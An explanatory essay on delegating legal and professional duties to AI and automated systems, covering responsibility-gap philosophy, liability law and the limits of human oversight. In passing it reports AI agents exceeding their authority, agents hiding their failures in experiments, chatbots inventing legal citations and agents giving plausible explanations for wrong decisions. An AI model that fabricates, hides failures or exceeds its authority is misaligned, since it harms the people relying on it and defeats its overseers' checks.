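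Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud in under two years, and that 93% of the 22,427 cases it had decided alone were wrong when the state rechecked them. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then reviewed most of the other cases, in which staff had played some part. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that by May 2017 it had reversed about 47.5% of those it had examined that year.

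The findings were therefore wrong much less often when staff took part, although the staff may have handled stronger cases. Even with staff involved, nearly half of the people accused were wrongly accused, which is a very poor result. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) attributes a similar figure, 92%, to the state auditor, but that figure comes from appeals, so it probably overstates the error rate.

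Both agencies treated a failure to reply as evidence against the person. People may not reply because they have moved or don't understand the letter, and a program cannot distinguish them by their silence from people who have something to hide. Michigan's notices made this problem worse. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports the auditor's finding that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people of fraud.

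### What a signature is for

Some lawyers have breached a different kind of duty by citing cases that AI invented. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis. The Supreme Court called this a "personal, nondelegable responsibility" in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), and held that the signer could not leave it even to a trusted subordinate. This is stricter than the usual non-delegable duty, because the signer must do some of the checking personally. A later amendment normally makes the law firm share the punishment, but the signer is still responsible.

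In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT for precedents to support a passenger's injury claim, and it made several up. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without reading the cases. The judge saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but fined both lawyers and their firm $5,000. The lawyers had stood by the cases even after the court questioned the cases' existence.

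Later courts have been less lenient. In June 2025 the High Court in London considered an £89 million claim in which 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The client had done the research, partly with AI, and the solicitor had relied on it. The court referred the solicitor to the profession's regulator. In July a federal judge in Alabama disqualified three lawyers, one for adding citations invented by ChatGPT to two filings and two for failing to check them.

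*Lacey v. State Farm* (2025) shows the harm most clearly. Michael Wilner, a retired judge appointed to handle part of the case, found a brief's authorities persuasive, looked them up, and discovered that some did not exist. He wrote that the invented material had almost ended up in a judicial order, and ordered the law firms to pay about $31,000. A judge can't check every citation in every brief, so the court relies on the signature to know who has checked them and whom to punish if nobody did.

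A program can check whether a case exists, and firms should use one. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports the view of a British legal taskforce that professionals may be negligent if they fail to use AI where a competent colleague would have used it. But a real case may not support the argument a lawyer cites it for. Even if software became better than lawyers at judging this, the court would still want somebody to defend the argument at the hearing. Sparrow and Flenady similarly require anyone who vouches for a machine's output to be able to defend it.

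*Lawyers using AI* (Pratt, 2026) discusses a consultation on the use of AI in preparing court documents, run by the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts in England and Wales. The Council provisionally saw no need for lawyers to declare that they had used AI to draft legal arguments, as long as a named lawyer took professional responsibility. But for witness statements at trial, it proposed a declaration that AI had not generated the content. The difference makes sense because a lawyer can adopt an argument that someone else wrote, while a witness is supposed to report what they remember.

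Company accounts work in a similar way. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the chief executive and chief financial officer of American public companies to certify each annual and quarterly report. They certify that they have reviewed it, that as far as they know it contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's controls. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years.

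An AI system could prepare the accounts and test the controls. If it also attached the executive's electronic signature, the certificate would be false, because the executive would not have reviewed anything. Requiring executives to sign does not guarantee that they pay much attention. They commonly ask their subordinates to sign certificates too, and may read little besides those. But executives who sign can no longer claim that the accounts were someone else's job.

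### Directors and the duty to oversee

Company directors have a looser duty, so they can delegate far more. Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports on compliance, and must not ignore the warnings it produces. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it. Nobody expected the directors to inspect the factories themselves, so software could presumably do much of the monitoring.

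Directors must still review some documents themselves. In 2011 an Australian court found that directors of the Centro property group had breached their duties by approving accounts that classed about A$2 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Managers and outside auditors had missed the error. The judge held that the directors should have read the accounts carefully and applied what they already knew about the company's debts. If an AI system had prepared the same accounts, the directors would probably have had no better excuse.

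*Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act* (Montagnani and Passador, 2026) considers AI that also shapes the board's decisions. Courts rarely second-guess directors' business decisions because they assume the directors exercised judgment. Montagnani and Passador argue that this deference is defensible only if algorithms assist that judgment and do not replace it, since courts would otherwise be protecting "abdication". They also worry that the paperwork required by the EU's AI Act could become a ritual that replaces real scrutiny.

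This seems right about decisions such as whether to close a factory. It is less clear how well directors need to understand the system. Boards have long relied on actuaries' models that few directors could explain, but they could question the actuary, who had a professional reputation to protect. Directors can question an AI system too, and will probably get a fluent answer, but the board needs some evidence of the system's accuracy besides its own answers about itself.

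### AI in financial compliance

Banks have used compliance software for decades, especially to find money laundering. In Britain, bank staff can commit a crime by failing to report a customer when they have reasonable grounds for suspicion. English courts have defined suspicion as thinking there is a "more than fanciful" possibility that the relevant facts exist. The software flags patterns such as repeated cash deposits just below a reporting threshold for an investigator, who decides whether the pattern has an innocent explanation.

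Most of the alerts are false alarms. The Bank Policy Institute, an American industry group, surveyed 19 banks in 2018 and found that they had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed some 640,000 suspicious activity reports. If each report came from a separate alert, about 96% of the alerts led to no report. Law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of the reports, but the rest were not necessarily mistaken, since investigators may use a report without telling the bank.

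Nobody can properly measure what share of laundering automated monitoring misses, because nobody has a list of all the laundering that took place. A bank can review a sample of transactions that fell just below the alert threshold, but this finds only what a reviewer would recognise. Laundering also goes undetected when a bank doesn't run transactions through its monitoring software, and improving the software doesn't fix that. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to American charges after failing for years to run 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, through its automated monitoring.

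Better models seem to reduce false alarms. Google said in 2023 that its system had found two to four times as many suspicious cases at HSBC while cutting alerts by more than 60%. Since then, companies have started selling agents that also investigate the alerts. Nasdaq Verafin, which makes software for fighting financial crime, announced agents in July 2025 and said its sanctions agent had reduced the work of reviewing alerts by more than 80%. CNBC reported in February 2026 that Goldman Sachs was developing agents with Anthropic for accounting and vetting clients.

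The 80% figure measures only work saved. A bank also needs to know how many true matches the agent dismissed, because an agent that closed every alert without reading it would save even more work. This is easier to test for sanctions than for suspicious transactions, because a tester can plant listed names among the sanctions alerts, while experienced investigators may disagree about which transactions are suspicious.

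Regulators have mostly not changed who is responsible when a firm uses AI. FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, treats its rules as technologically neutral, so a firm that uses AI still has the same duty to supervise its business. In December 2025 it warned of AI agents that act without human approval, exceed their intended authority or make decisions that are hard to trace. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, including the regime that makes named senior managers accountable for parts of a firm. The law firm Freshfields notes that British policymakers are now considering how such frameworks will work as firms move from AI that assists decisions to AI that makes them.

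Under these rules, a bank may let an agent close routine alerts, but a senior manager may have to justify that choice to the regulator. Reading the agent's explanations would be poor preparation, because the agent can give a plausible explanation for an alert it closed wrongly. The manager could test the agent on old alerts from cases that ended in convictions, but those cases contain little evidence about the methods of money launderers who have never been caught.

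## Who answers when a delegated duty is breached

Suppose a bank's AI agent closes an alert about a customer who is laundering money by a method no investigator has seen before. The manager who approved the agent tested it thoroughly, and its developer described its limits honestly. A regulator may still fine the bank, but it is not obvious that anyone deserves blame. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines would make such cases increasingly common.

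### The arguments of Matthias and Sparrow

Matthias starts with ordinary products, where responsibility follows control. If you burn your house down while using a candle normally, you are responsible, because you knew how candles behave and could control this one. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no buyer expects to have to control an explosion.

A machine that learns while in use can break this pattern. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower adapt to the traffic in the building and leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, since the system had changed its own settings after installation. The argument can be set out as follows:

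1. It is just to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose otherwise.
2. Neither the makers nor the operators of learning machines have enough control over some of the things these machines do.
3. The machines cannot be responsible themselves.
4. So there are outcomes for which it is unjust to hold anyone responsible.

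Matthias more or less takes the third premise for granted, considers it unrealistic to give up such machines, and concludes that morality and law will have to find some way to deal with the gap. Having an expert check every output would not help, because some of these machines are meant for places that have no expert, such as rural clinics without a pathologist.

The second premise is weaker than it looks, because most current language models do not change after release unless the company updates them, so a delegator can test the version it will use. Matthias replies in a footnote that a statistic about how well most lifts perform does not rule out a particular error. That is true, but somebody who knowingly accepts a 3% chance of harming other people has controlled the risk, though not the outcome. Matthias also concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without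 proper warnings, but calls this "a different point". Much of the later debate is about whether it is different.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies a similar argument to weapons that choose their own targets. In one example, an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, not because of a malfunction but because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources.

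1. Fighting a war justly requires that there is someone whom it is fair to hold responsible for the deaths in it.
2. It is unfair to hold the programmers responsible, because an autonomous weapon can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged.
3. It is unfair to hold the commanding officer responsible, because the officer's orders do not determine what the weapon attacks.
4. Nobody can hold the weapon responsible, because punishment requires something that can suffer.
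5. So it is unethical to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow defends the first premise by saying that we treat enemies like vermin if nobody takes responsibility for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for a commander to control them but understand too little to be responsible themselves.

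Sparrow accepted that the weapons of 2007 were more like artillery, whose users are responsible for shells that land off target. The argument therefore applies only to weapons above some level of autonomy, which Sparrow does not specify exactly. Champagne and Tonkens reply in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapons do. A general who volunteered for this could hardly complain of unfair treatment, but it is less clear that the general would deserve blame for a bombing they could not have prevented.

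### Five possible gaps

Danaher describes a European Commission report on driverless cars that distinguishes five gaps. They can be illustrated with software that wrongly renews a prescription.

| Gap | What would be missing |
| --- | --- |
| Public account | Someone who has to explain the renewal publicly |
| Blame | Someone who deserves blame for it |
| Compensation | Someone who has to pay the injured patient |
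| Duty to prevent harm | Someone who was obliged to make the system safe |
| Disposition to take responsibility | Someone who makes a habit of treating the system's mistakes as their own concern |

Matthias's argument is mainly about blame and does not show that the duty to prevent harm disappears. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter that denies there is necessarily a responsibility gap, argues that developers must think harder about possible harm when they cannot predict what a system will decide. Compensation does not depend on blame either, and Matthias mentions insurance and taxation as ways to spread the cost of accidents that were nobody's fault.

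The chapter also distinguishes a true gap from cases in which many people share the responsibility. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, killing nearly 200 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, nobody checked that they were shut, and the designers had not fitted a warning light for the captain. Several people were responsible, and the difficulty was working out how responsible each of them was. Robodebt is closer to the ferry case than to Matthias's lifts, because officials knew of the legal problem.

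### Tracing harm to designers and users

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, agree that the gaps are real but deny that learning machines are their only cause. A partly automated car involves a driver, a manufacturer, several software companies, other drivers whose data trained the system, and the agencies that set standards and issue licences. After a crash, each may have a good excuse. Bureaucracies produced such situations long before AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think explainable software or a new liability law would deal with only part of the problem.

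They propose designing systems for "meaningful human control", which Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven in 2018 and which has two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the whole system, including the people in it, to respond to the reasons that matter. Robodebt failed this condition because its software did not account for what a person had earned in a particular fortnight. Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own responsibility for it. It is doubtful that anyone at the pharmacy in *Baker* met this condition, since the pharmacist never saw the warning and the supervisor considered the software unfinished.

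If an institution appoints someone to understand and watch an AI system before delegating a duty to it, that person has the duty to prevent harm, and the public has someone to question. The appointment also encourages a willingness to take responsibility, though a job description cannot guarantee it. The question of blame is only partly resolved, because even a person who understands the system and watches it carefully may be unable to prevent an error. Compensation requires a separate rule about who pays.

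Other philosophers use existing relationships to work out who is responsible. Danaher cites comparisons with supervisors, who answer for staff they do not fully control, and with the owners of trained animals. These comparisons make it more plausible that someone can be responsible without controlling each outcome. But the people held responsible in this way may be too powerful to hold to account. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), Matthias said that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, as well as rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

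### Denying that there is a gap

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, thinks the debate is confused. As Danaher summarises the argument, if someone can trace the harm to a person, that person is responsible and there is no gap; if nobody can, and machines are not fitting targets of blame, then it is a mistake to want to blame anyone.

One of Matthias's examples supports this. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost, but sees a responsibility gap if the vehicle steers itself into the hole after learning from the terrain. Tigard can reasonably ask why the second case isn't just another accident.

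One possible argument for compensation is that accidents with delegated duties often hurt people who did not choose the risk. A hospital that installs diagnostic software may save money, but the patient whose cancer it misses never agreed to that risk. This is a good reason for the hospital to pay the patient, but a weak reason to blame anyone. Tigard therefore addresses the blame gap by showing that no deserved blame is missing, but leaves open whether anyone owes compensation. The patient can still ask for an explanation, and somebody still has to prevent the next error. Danaher, by contrast, accepts that gaps exist and welcomes some of them.

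Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, suggest why this disagreement persists. On one view, people are responsible if they have certain capacities, such as control and knowledge, and blaming them is right only if they have those capacities. On the other view, which goes back to the philosopher Peter Strawson, responsibility consists in our practices of resenting, praising and forgiving one another. Oimann and Tollon found no one who holds the second view and believes in responsibility gaps.

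The second view has to explain how a whole society could be wrong about who is responsible. Toddlers would not become responsible just because most people started to blame them. Defenders of the view answer that blame must also be fitting, but it is hard to explain why blaming a toddler is unfitting without mentioning what toddlers can understand and control. Tigard describes responsibility as a flexible process that can include new technologies. If so, the process also needs a limit of this kind, or a company could escape blame by persuading the public to blame its software.

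### AI systems as group agents

Christian List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some AI systems could themselves be responsible. List and Philip Pettit had earlier argued that a company can be responsible for what it does even if no individual in it is fully responsible. To be responsible, the company must face a choice that matters morally, be able to understand and judge the options, and control which one it takes. These conditions don't require a biological body, so an AI system could in principle meet them too.

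Sparrow's objection that machines cannot suffer would apply equally to companies, which courts regularly punish. But a fine takes money from a company's owners, and managers can lose their jobs over a scandal, so people inside the company have a reason to behave better. An AI system has no shareholders or staff to motivate in this way. A law could close the compensation gap by requiring the system to hold money or insurance. A system that could reliably explain its decisions might close the gap in public account, but the experiments in which agents hid their failures are a reason to doubt that AI systems would do so reliably.

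Whether the blame gap closes depends on which of the two views of responsibility is right. The other two gaps could even widen, because a developer who can point to a responsible machine has less reason to feel responsible. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the legal status of "electronic persons". More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the next year, and the EU has not adopted the idea.

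### Non-delegable duties

Courts cannot wait for philosophers to agree. In July 2000 Annie Woodland, aged ten, got into difficulty during a school swimming lesson and suffered a serious brain injury. Essex County Council was responsible for the school, but an independent contractor had supplied the swimming teacher and the lifeguard. English law does not normally make a person who chooses a contractor carefully pay for the contractor's negligence. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that the council could nevertheless be liable. Lord Sumption set out five features of such cases:

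1. The person harmed is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant, like a child, a patient or a prisoner.
2. An existing relationship puts that person in the defendant's care, so that the defendant has a positive duty to protect them.
3. The person has no control over how the defendant performs the duty.
4. The defendant has handed to a third party something that is an integral part of the duty, along with the care or control that goes with it.
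5. The third party was negligent in doing exactly that.

The High Court later found that the teacher and the lifeguard had been negligent, which made the council liable. Lord Sumption also said that a school is not liable in this way for the negligence of a bus driver or of a museum that its pupils visit, because it has not handed over control of the children.

A patient in an emergency department easily satisfies the first three of these criteria, but the user of a social network is not in the platform's care. A platform that delegates moderation therefore has no duty of this kind to the people whose posts it removes, although statutes such as the Digital Services Act may give them other rights.

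The fifth criterion is hard to apply to AI because it requires negligence, and software cannot be negligent. If the developer was careless, a court can treat the developer as the third party. If everyone was careful and the software still missed a tumour, *Woodland* does not settle whether a court should look for a careless person or ask whether a competent radiologist would have missed it too.

### The British legal statement of 2026

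In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that promotes the use of English law for new technology, published a legal statement on liability for AI harms. A team of barristers wrote it under Sir Geoffrey Vos, the senior judge who chairs the taskforce. The statement does not bind courts, but judges have adopted the group's earlier ones, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* It covers only unintentional harm, and Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* notes that it leaves out issues arising from public authorities' use of AI. It would therefore be of limited help in a British case like Robodebt.

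The statement starts from the premise that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be liable for anything, so nobody can be vicariously liable for one. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrongs even if the employer did nothing wrong, but it requires a wrong by an employee. If a careless clerk causes harm, the victim can sue the employer without showing that the employer was careless. If software replaces the clerk, the victim may have to prove that whoever chose, tested or supervised it was careless, which is usually harder. Delegating a task to software rather than an employee can therefore leave a victim without compensation.

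Non-delegable duties close some of this gap. In the statement's example, an NHS trust, the kind of public body that runs English hospitals, buys a diagnostic tool and cannot escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, explains that this is because diagnosis is integral to the care the trust has undertaken to provide. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) adds that the holder of such a duty is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. That suggests a generous reading of the fifth criterion in *Woodland*, but no court has yet tested it.

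A trust that has compensated a patient may be able to recover some of the money from the party actually at fault, such as the developer. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) reports that the trust can seek this contribution under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, which applies only if that party is also liable for the patient's injury. According to *FutureProof*, developers may owe patients a duty of care if they should have known that their tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to notice.

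Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) considers a clinician who reasonably relies on an AI tool that turns out to be wrong. The clinician was not negligent, so a claim based on the clinician's negligence fails. The patient might try product liability, which does not require fault, but in Britain it covers goods, and software alone probably does not count. The patient's chances could depend on whether the AI was built into a scanner or was a chatbot on the doctor's computer. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review this.

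Refusing to use AI can also expose a professional to liability. According to the statement, a radiologist could be negligent for not using a system that was highly effective at finding tumours and available at reasonable cost. So could an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud in a very large number of similar transactions. A professional can still defend the decision not to use AI if a responsible body of colleagues would have made the same decision and their reasons withstand logical analysis.

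The statement draws nearly the opposite conclusion about autonomy to Matthias. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for the harm it causes. Like Sparrow, who compared autonomous weapons with children to argue that responsibility breaks down, the statement compares AI with children, but it argues that liability survives because courts do not usually excuse a careless adult when a child's choice came between the carelessness and the harm.

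The difference arises because a court asks whether someone carelessly created a foreseeable risk, not whether they controlled the particular outcome. But Matthias's problem partly remains. Mandagere notes that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found it hard to predict how the system failed. The makers of general-purpose models will usually not be liable for uses they could not foresee.

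Claimants must also prove that the breach caused the harm. This can be easier with an AI, because an expert can rerun the prompt and vary it to see what changes the answer, which is impossible with a doctor's memory. But this works only if somebody kept the prompt and the same version of the model is still available. If a developer or a professional should have kept records and did not, a court may give the claimant the benefit of the doubt.

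### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt looked for flights on Air Canada's website. Its chatbot said customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days after buying a ticket. According to another page, the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, and the airline refused.

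In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took Air Canada to be suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal also found that customers did not have to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

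The decision does not bind other courts, and the sum was small. Still, it closed the compensation gap without determining what kind of agent a chatbot is. English law would probably reach a similar result, since the 2026 statement says that a business that presents a chatbot as speaking for it will generally be liable for negligent misrepresentation.

### Defective software in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive requires manufacturers to compensate people for harm caused by defective products, even if the manufacturer was not careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Unlike current British law, it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

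Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. The directive's introductory text says that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. Matthias's lift manufacturer could therefore not excuse itself by saying that the lifts had taught themselves. It might still have a defence if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this defence.

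The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose what it knows, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, claimants may only have to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover the wrongful removal of a post or purely financial losses, such as those of a traveller misled about a fare or a benefit claimant with a false debt. It makes the manufacturer pay, not the hospital or office that used the software, unless that hospital or office has substantially modified it. The EU had proposed a second directive to make fault-based claims involving AI easier,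 but dropped it.

### Whether people blame delegators less

The law cannot make people think worse of a delegator, even when it holds the delegator liable. In Bartling and Fischbacher's *Shifting the Blame* (2012), participants could choose between a fair and an unfair division of money or leave the choice to another participant. When the second participant chose the unfair division, the people who lost out punished mainly that participant rather than the one who had delegated.

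*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which people could delegate a task that affected others to either a person or a machine. Delegators avoided punishment more easily when they chose the machine, even though a machine has no earnings to lose in their place. This could encourage people to give machines the decisions that are likely to hurt someone. However, the stakes in a laboratory are small, and participants do not have a reputation to protect as a hospital or a bank does.

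*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman et al., 2023) found a similar pattern in eight studies of hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a human did, and less inclined to hold the company responsible or legally liable. This was mainly because they did not think the algorithm was prejudiced. Companies also got less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality.

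By contrast, Leo and Huh (2020) found that when customer service failed, people held a robot less responsible than a human employee, but held the company more responsible when it had used a robot. The findings may differ because they concern different kinds of wrong. Discrimination angers people partly because of the motive behind it, which an algorithm seems to lack, whereas a customer with a ruined order cares mainly about who was in charge. If so, a delegator can expect more leniency when software treats people unfairly than when it is incompetent. This is worrying because people may never learn that an algorithm rejected them unfairly, whereas they often notice a bad order immediately.

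In three studies, Joo (2024) found that people blamed an AI more for wrongdoing if they thought it had a more human-like mind, and warned that companies could use AI as a scapegoat. A company that gives its agent a name and a friendly manner may therefore shift blame from itself to the agent. If a person was supposed to check the agent's work, the blame may fall on that person instead.

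## What human oversight can and cannot do

Whether that person deserves the blame depends on what they could have done about the mistake. An overseer may have to approve each decision before it takes effect, like the doctors in the first phase of Utah's pilot. Engineers call this "human in the loop". The overseer may instead watch the system at work and step in if something looks wrong, which engineers call "human on the loop", or set the rules beforehand and audit the results. Full delegation rules out approval of each case but allows watching and auditing.

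Someone who approves each case needs enough time to examine it and must see the facts as well as the system's conclusion. They should be competent to decide the case alone and free to refuse approval without being punished for slowing things down. An auditor can take longer over each case but needs independent records and the authority to change the rule.

Someone who watches a system depends on its warnings. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent out millions of orders while trying to fill 212 from customers. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that the system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and its staff did not act on them. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the servers where it worked, which made the problem worse. Knight lost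 more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its staff had the authority to stop trading, but they lacked a warning they would recognise and enough time to diagnose the problem.

MIT Sloan's *A framework for determining when AI can make decisions* describes a matrix that uses ambiguity and risk to determine how people and AI should share decisions. Those criteria are sensible, but the number of cases also matters.

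### Seconds per case

The time available for each case is the number of reviewers multiplied by the seconds each spends reviewing, divided by the number of cases. Suppose software at a benefits office makes 12,000 decisions a day and ten members of staff must approve them. If each spends seven hours a day (25,200 seconds) on this, they have:

10 × 25,200 / 12,000 = 21 seconds per case

If a proper review takes four minutes, the office needs about 115 reviewers. Its ten can properly review only 1,050 cases a day.

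Human reviewers sometimes spend very little time on each decision. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had picked out the claims, and a former Cigna doctor said signing off 50 at a time took ten seconds. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete, and said the procedure speeds up payment for routine tests.

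Reviewing every decision briefly can cause more errors than it corrects. Suppose the benefits software gets 2% of its decisions wrong, which is 240 a day. Reviewers notice 20% of errors when they spend 21 seconds on each decision, and 80% when they spend four minutes. At either speed, they wrongly overturn 1% of the correct decisions they review. Suppose also that half of each day's errors are among the 1,050 decisions with the software's lowest confidence scores.

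| What the ten reviewers do | Errors corrected | Correct decisions overturned | Errors at the end of the day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 240 |
| Skim all 12,000 cases | 48 | 118 | 310 |
| Study 1,050 cases chosen at random | 17 | 10 | 233 |
| Study the 1,050 least certain cases | 96 | 9 | 153 |

Skimming does harm here because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. Studying the least certain cases works best, but it misses the 120 errors the software made with confidence. Only the random sample would reveal that these errors exist, so the office should have its reviewers spend some of their time on a random sample, even though this corrects few errors directly.

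Hernström and colleagues (2025) tested a similar division of reviewers' time in a Swedish breast screening trial. They randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the usual reading of their mammograms by two radiologists or to a system in which AI scored each image first. Two radiologists then read the highest-scoring images and one read the rest. Screening with AI detected 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. Because a radiologist still looked at every image, the trial supports using AI to direct human attention but provides little evidence about removing human review.

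### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

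An institution might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee confirm whatever the software recommends. European data protection authorities have long said that this is not enough and that the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this standard to drivers Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud, and found that human involvement in most of the dismissals was little more than symbolic.

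The EU Court of Justice went further in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21) that December. SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts, had given a woman a low score, and a bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the person affected would have had no effective remedy, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency would not have to. The Court did not define "draws strongly", and the ruling may still not cover a bank that can show its staff often depart from the score.

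Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when their own checking would have shown it to be wrong. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time per case, so an office that spends 21 seconds on each one could satisfy much of the wording.

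The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed these duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products already covered by EU safety law. The Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage and eligibility for public benefits, but not ordinary content moderation.

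### Whether overseers catch mistakes

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that people cannot provide the oversight most of them require. If overseers seldom catch mistakes, the policies make a faulty algorithm easier to justify but no safer. Green proposed that an agency must first justify using an algorithm at all, then produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would review that justification before the agency could use the algorithm.

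An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, published in 2025, supports the diagnosis. About 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a discriminatory AI system. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice. Their decisions showed less gender bias when the AI was fair, but their own prejudices still had an influence. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override the AI.

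Discrimination is particularly hard for an overseer to catch, because the rejection of one qualified woman may have an innocent explanation. The pattern appears only when someone compares many decisions, which is an auditor's task.

Even experts can miss errors that are visible in a single case. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms to classify, along with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The figures for very experienced radiologists were 82% and 46%. Experience evidently helped, but wrong suggestions still nearly halved the very experienced radiologists' accuracy.

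Errors are also harder to catch when a system is accurate, because its overseers rarely see one. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A reviewer whose software is wrong once in a thousand cases may miss an even larger share of the errors.

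Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination tended to beat both, apparently because people could tell when to trust the AI. When the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse.

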